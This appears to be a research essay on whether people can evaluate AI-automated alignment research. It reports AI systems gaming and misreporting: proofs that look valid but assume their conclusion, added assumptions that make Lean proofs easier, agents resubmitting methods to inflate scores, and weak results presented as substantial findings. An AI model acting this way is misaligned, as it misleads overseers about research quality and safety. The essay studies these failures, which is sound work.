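Alignment research has no problem whose importance is as widely accepted as that of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Some people he has met think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. A prize does not establish that a problem is important either. The $500 prize for natural latents came from the people who had proposed the idea, so it shows that they wanted the answer but not that other researchers did.

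A record of failed attempts is also less informative. The natural latents conjecture had been a public challenge for only about a year, and few people had worked on it. Even a long record would mainly show that a problem was hard, and a hard theorem about a badly chosen definition is no more useful than an easy one. After the Lean proof appeared, someone asked Lorell whether the problem had been so hard because a theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, and Lorell did not know. If a theory is missing, the proof may contain hints of it, but if the conjecture is unnatural, solving it may have taught people very little.

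Specialists can still recognise a new method. Once somebody has made the natural latents proof readable, an information theorist could say whether it contains an idea worth using elsewhere. That would establish its value to information theory, but judging its value to alignment also requires knowing how real models represent concepts, and few people know both subjects well.

Later use was the most reliable sign of significance in mathematics, but people may not be able to wait for it in alignment theory. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and the theory of relativity corrected them. In alignment, the decisive experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Citations from other theorists are not enough in the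 meantime, because a whole field can build on the same wrong definition. A theorem that led engineers to change how they train or test models would be more convincing evidence.

Alignment theory has one advantage over pure mathematics in that people can test some of its assumptions on existing systems. For the off-switch theorem, a researcher could estimate an agent's values from half of its choices and try to predict the other half. If the predictions failed, the proof would hardly be worth studying. If they succeeded, the theorem would deserve more attention, though a more capable agent might behave differently.

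### Can people evaluate conceptual work?

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they only need to see whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, they use experiments or formal methods. He includes mathematics here because it has strong methods of checking. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

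Alignment theory often combines mathematics, such as checking a proof about agents, with conceptual research, such as deciding whether the proof uses the right definition of an agent. Carlsmith lists attempts to formalize agency among his examples of conceptual work. He worries about this kind of research because people have a poor record of settling questions in philosophy, politics and futurism. But he thinks philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good, even when they disagree about its conclusion.

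Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful about automating alignment research. He wants AI systems that match the best human researchers, so that people would not have to judge work far beyond their own abilities. People could also examine how a system produced its work. A researcher who trusts a colleague to be making an honest effort does not need to search every page for deception, and experiments on AI systems' behavior might eventually justify some of the same trust in AI.

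AI systems could also help check arguments, for example by breaking them into smaller parts or debating them in front of a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how far this can go. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task divided up and AI systems arguing both sides. But he points out that researchers can test such methods, for instance by putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether AI helps those people find the mistakes.

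The same experiment would work for alignment theory. Researchers could take several correct theorems, give some of them unrealistic assumptions, and ask theorists which ones still apply to real models. This would test how well theorists judge whether assumptions are realistic, which Lean cannot check. But somebody would have to know the right answers in advance, and nobody knows them for the most important assumptions.

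Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic about AI output. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), he described giving AI systems technical problems from his own research. Their proofs looked plausible, but when he read them closely, he found a step that assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in those from OpenAI's o1. The flawed steps puzzled him. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so he had expected the models to write valid steps but fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, they seemed more likely to produce convincing proofs than correct ones.

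A colleague predicted that Demski would soon need a team of mathematicians to find the flaws. Demski replied that he could ask the model for a version of the proof that a computer could check, and count the attempt as a failure if the model could not provide one. Models can now often pass this test, as the natural latents proof shows. In another 2025 post, Demski asked whether anyone knew of a case where a language model's new insight had helped a scientific or mathematical project. Cole Wyeth predicted that nobody would find one. The unit-distance disproof has since provided an example in mathematics.

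Machine checking does not fully solve Demski's problem. Lean rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion halfway through, but it accepts a theorem whose assumptions contain most of the difficulty, as in the off-switch example. The person who had independently formalized the natural latents conjecture reported seeing AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. A reader can catch this by comparing the theorem with the original question, but only if somebody stated the question clearly beforehand. When an AI system chooses both the question and the definitions, the reader has nothing to compare the theorem with.

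One critic told Demski that an AI system that produces convincing nonsense just doesn't work very well. The critic argued that its ideas for improving AI would be as bad as its ideas for making AI safe, so it could not speed up dangerous progress. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a model and discard it if it doesn't, but they can't test long-term effects as quickly, so they are more likely to keep bad ideas about those effects.

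The critic also thought it hardly mattered whether the AI gave a wrong answer or admitted it had none, because companies would build more powerful systems either way. Demski thought an honest "I don't know" would be much better, but conceded this depends on companies being willing to listen.

### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extended this worry in May 2026. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research don't deliberately sabotage it, a company could end up with a persuasive but badly mistaken case that its next system is safe.

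Proving a mathematical result counts as a "crisp" task because experts can agree on whether a proof succeeds. The danger comes from tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a result about today's models implies for a more capable one. Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI researcher might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

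Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose a company has five arguments that its new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But if all five use the same definition of a goal, and there is a 5% chance that this definition doesn't fit the system, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5%. Confirming every proof in Lean would not change this figure. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, so a large number of AI-written arguments may together provide much less evidence than they seem to.

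Bowkis and colleagues argue this point without measuring or estimating how often such errors occur, and they acknowledge that human research has undetected errors too. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about experiments. He thinks people can evaluate most experimental work on alignment about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues reply that somebody must still decide what the experiments show about a system that nobody can safely test. Carlsmith accepts that a final safety case requires some conceptual judgement, but he is cautiously optimistic that the first automated alignment researchers will not need major conceptual advances.

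### When success is measurable

The best results so far come from problems where people had already agreed on a measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours.

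Each method's score was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests by multiplying them and taking a root, so a zero on any one test made the combined score zero. They also hid one test from the agents, and on that test the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

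Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each result and reported the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

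One of their side experiments shows the risk of judging ideas by how original they look. They told some agents to use only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The tests showed this quickly, but an alignment theorist choosing between two unfamiliar definitions usually has no such test and might prefer the one that looks more original.

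Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research closer to that kind. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments.

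The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both papers got 2 out of 4 for significance. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A run with another company's model on one of the questions had almost all the same problems.

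This study covers only two papers, both about experimental machine learning rather than theory. The authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in more depth than an ordinary referee. Conference reviews are a poor alternative. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers.

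The study also gives some evidence that AI can help check research. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. However, the agents' own AI review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, so its correct rejection of these two papers does not show that it can tell good work from bad. Testing that would require giving it good papers too.

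A shortage of reviewers could be a problem even if AI-written theory improves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work for a few weeks on optimization theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part of the work they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Alignment theory has fewer specialists than those fields, and these specialists would have to check the definitions as well as the proofs.

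The method of Kirgis and colleagues could show whether AI systems choose good definitions. A theorist with an unpublished result could give an AI system only the informal question, such as when an agent will accept being switched off. The theorist could then grade the system's definitions and assumptions before reading any proof. Because the theorist might unfairly mark down an approach unlike their own, a second judge who trains real models could help by assessing whether the assumptions hold for those models.
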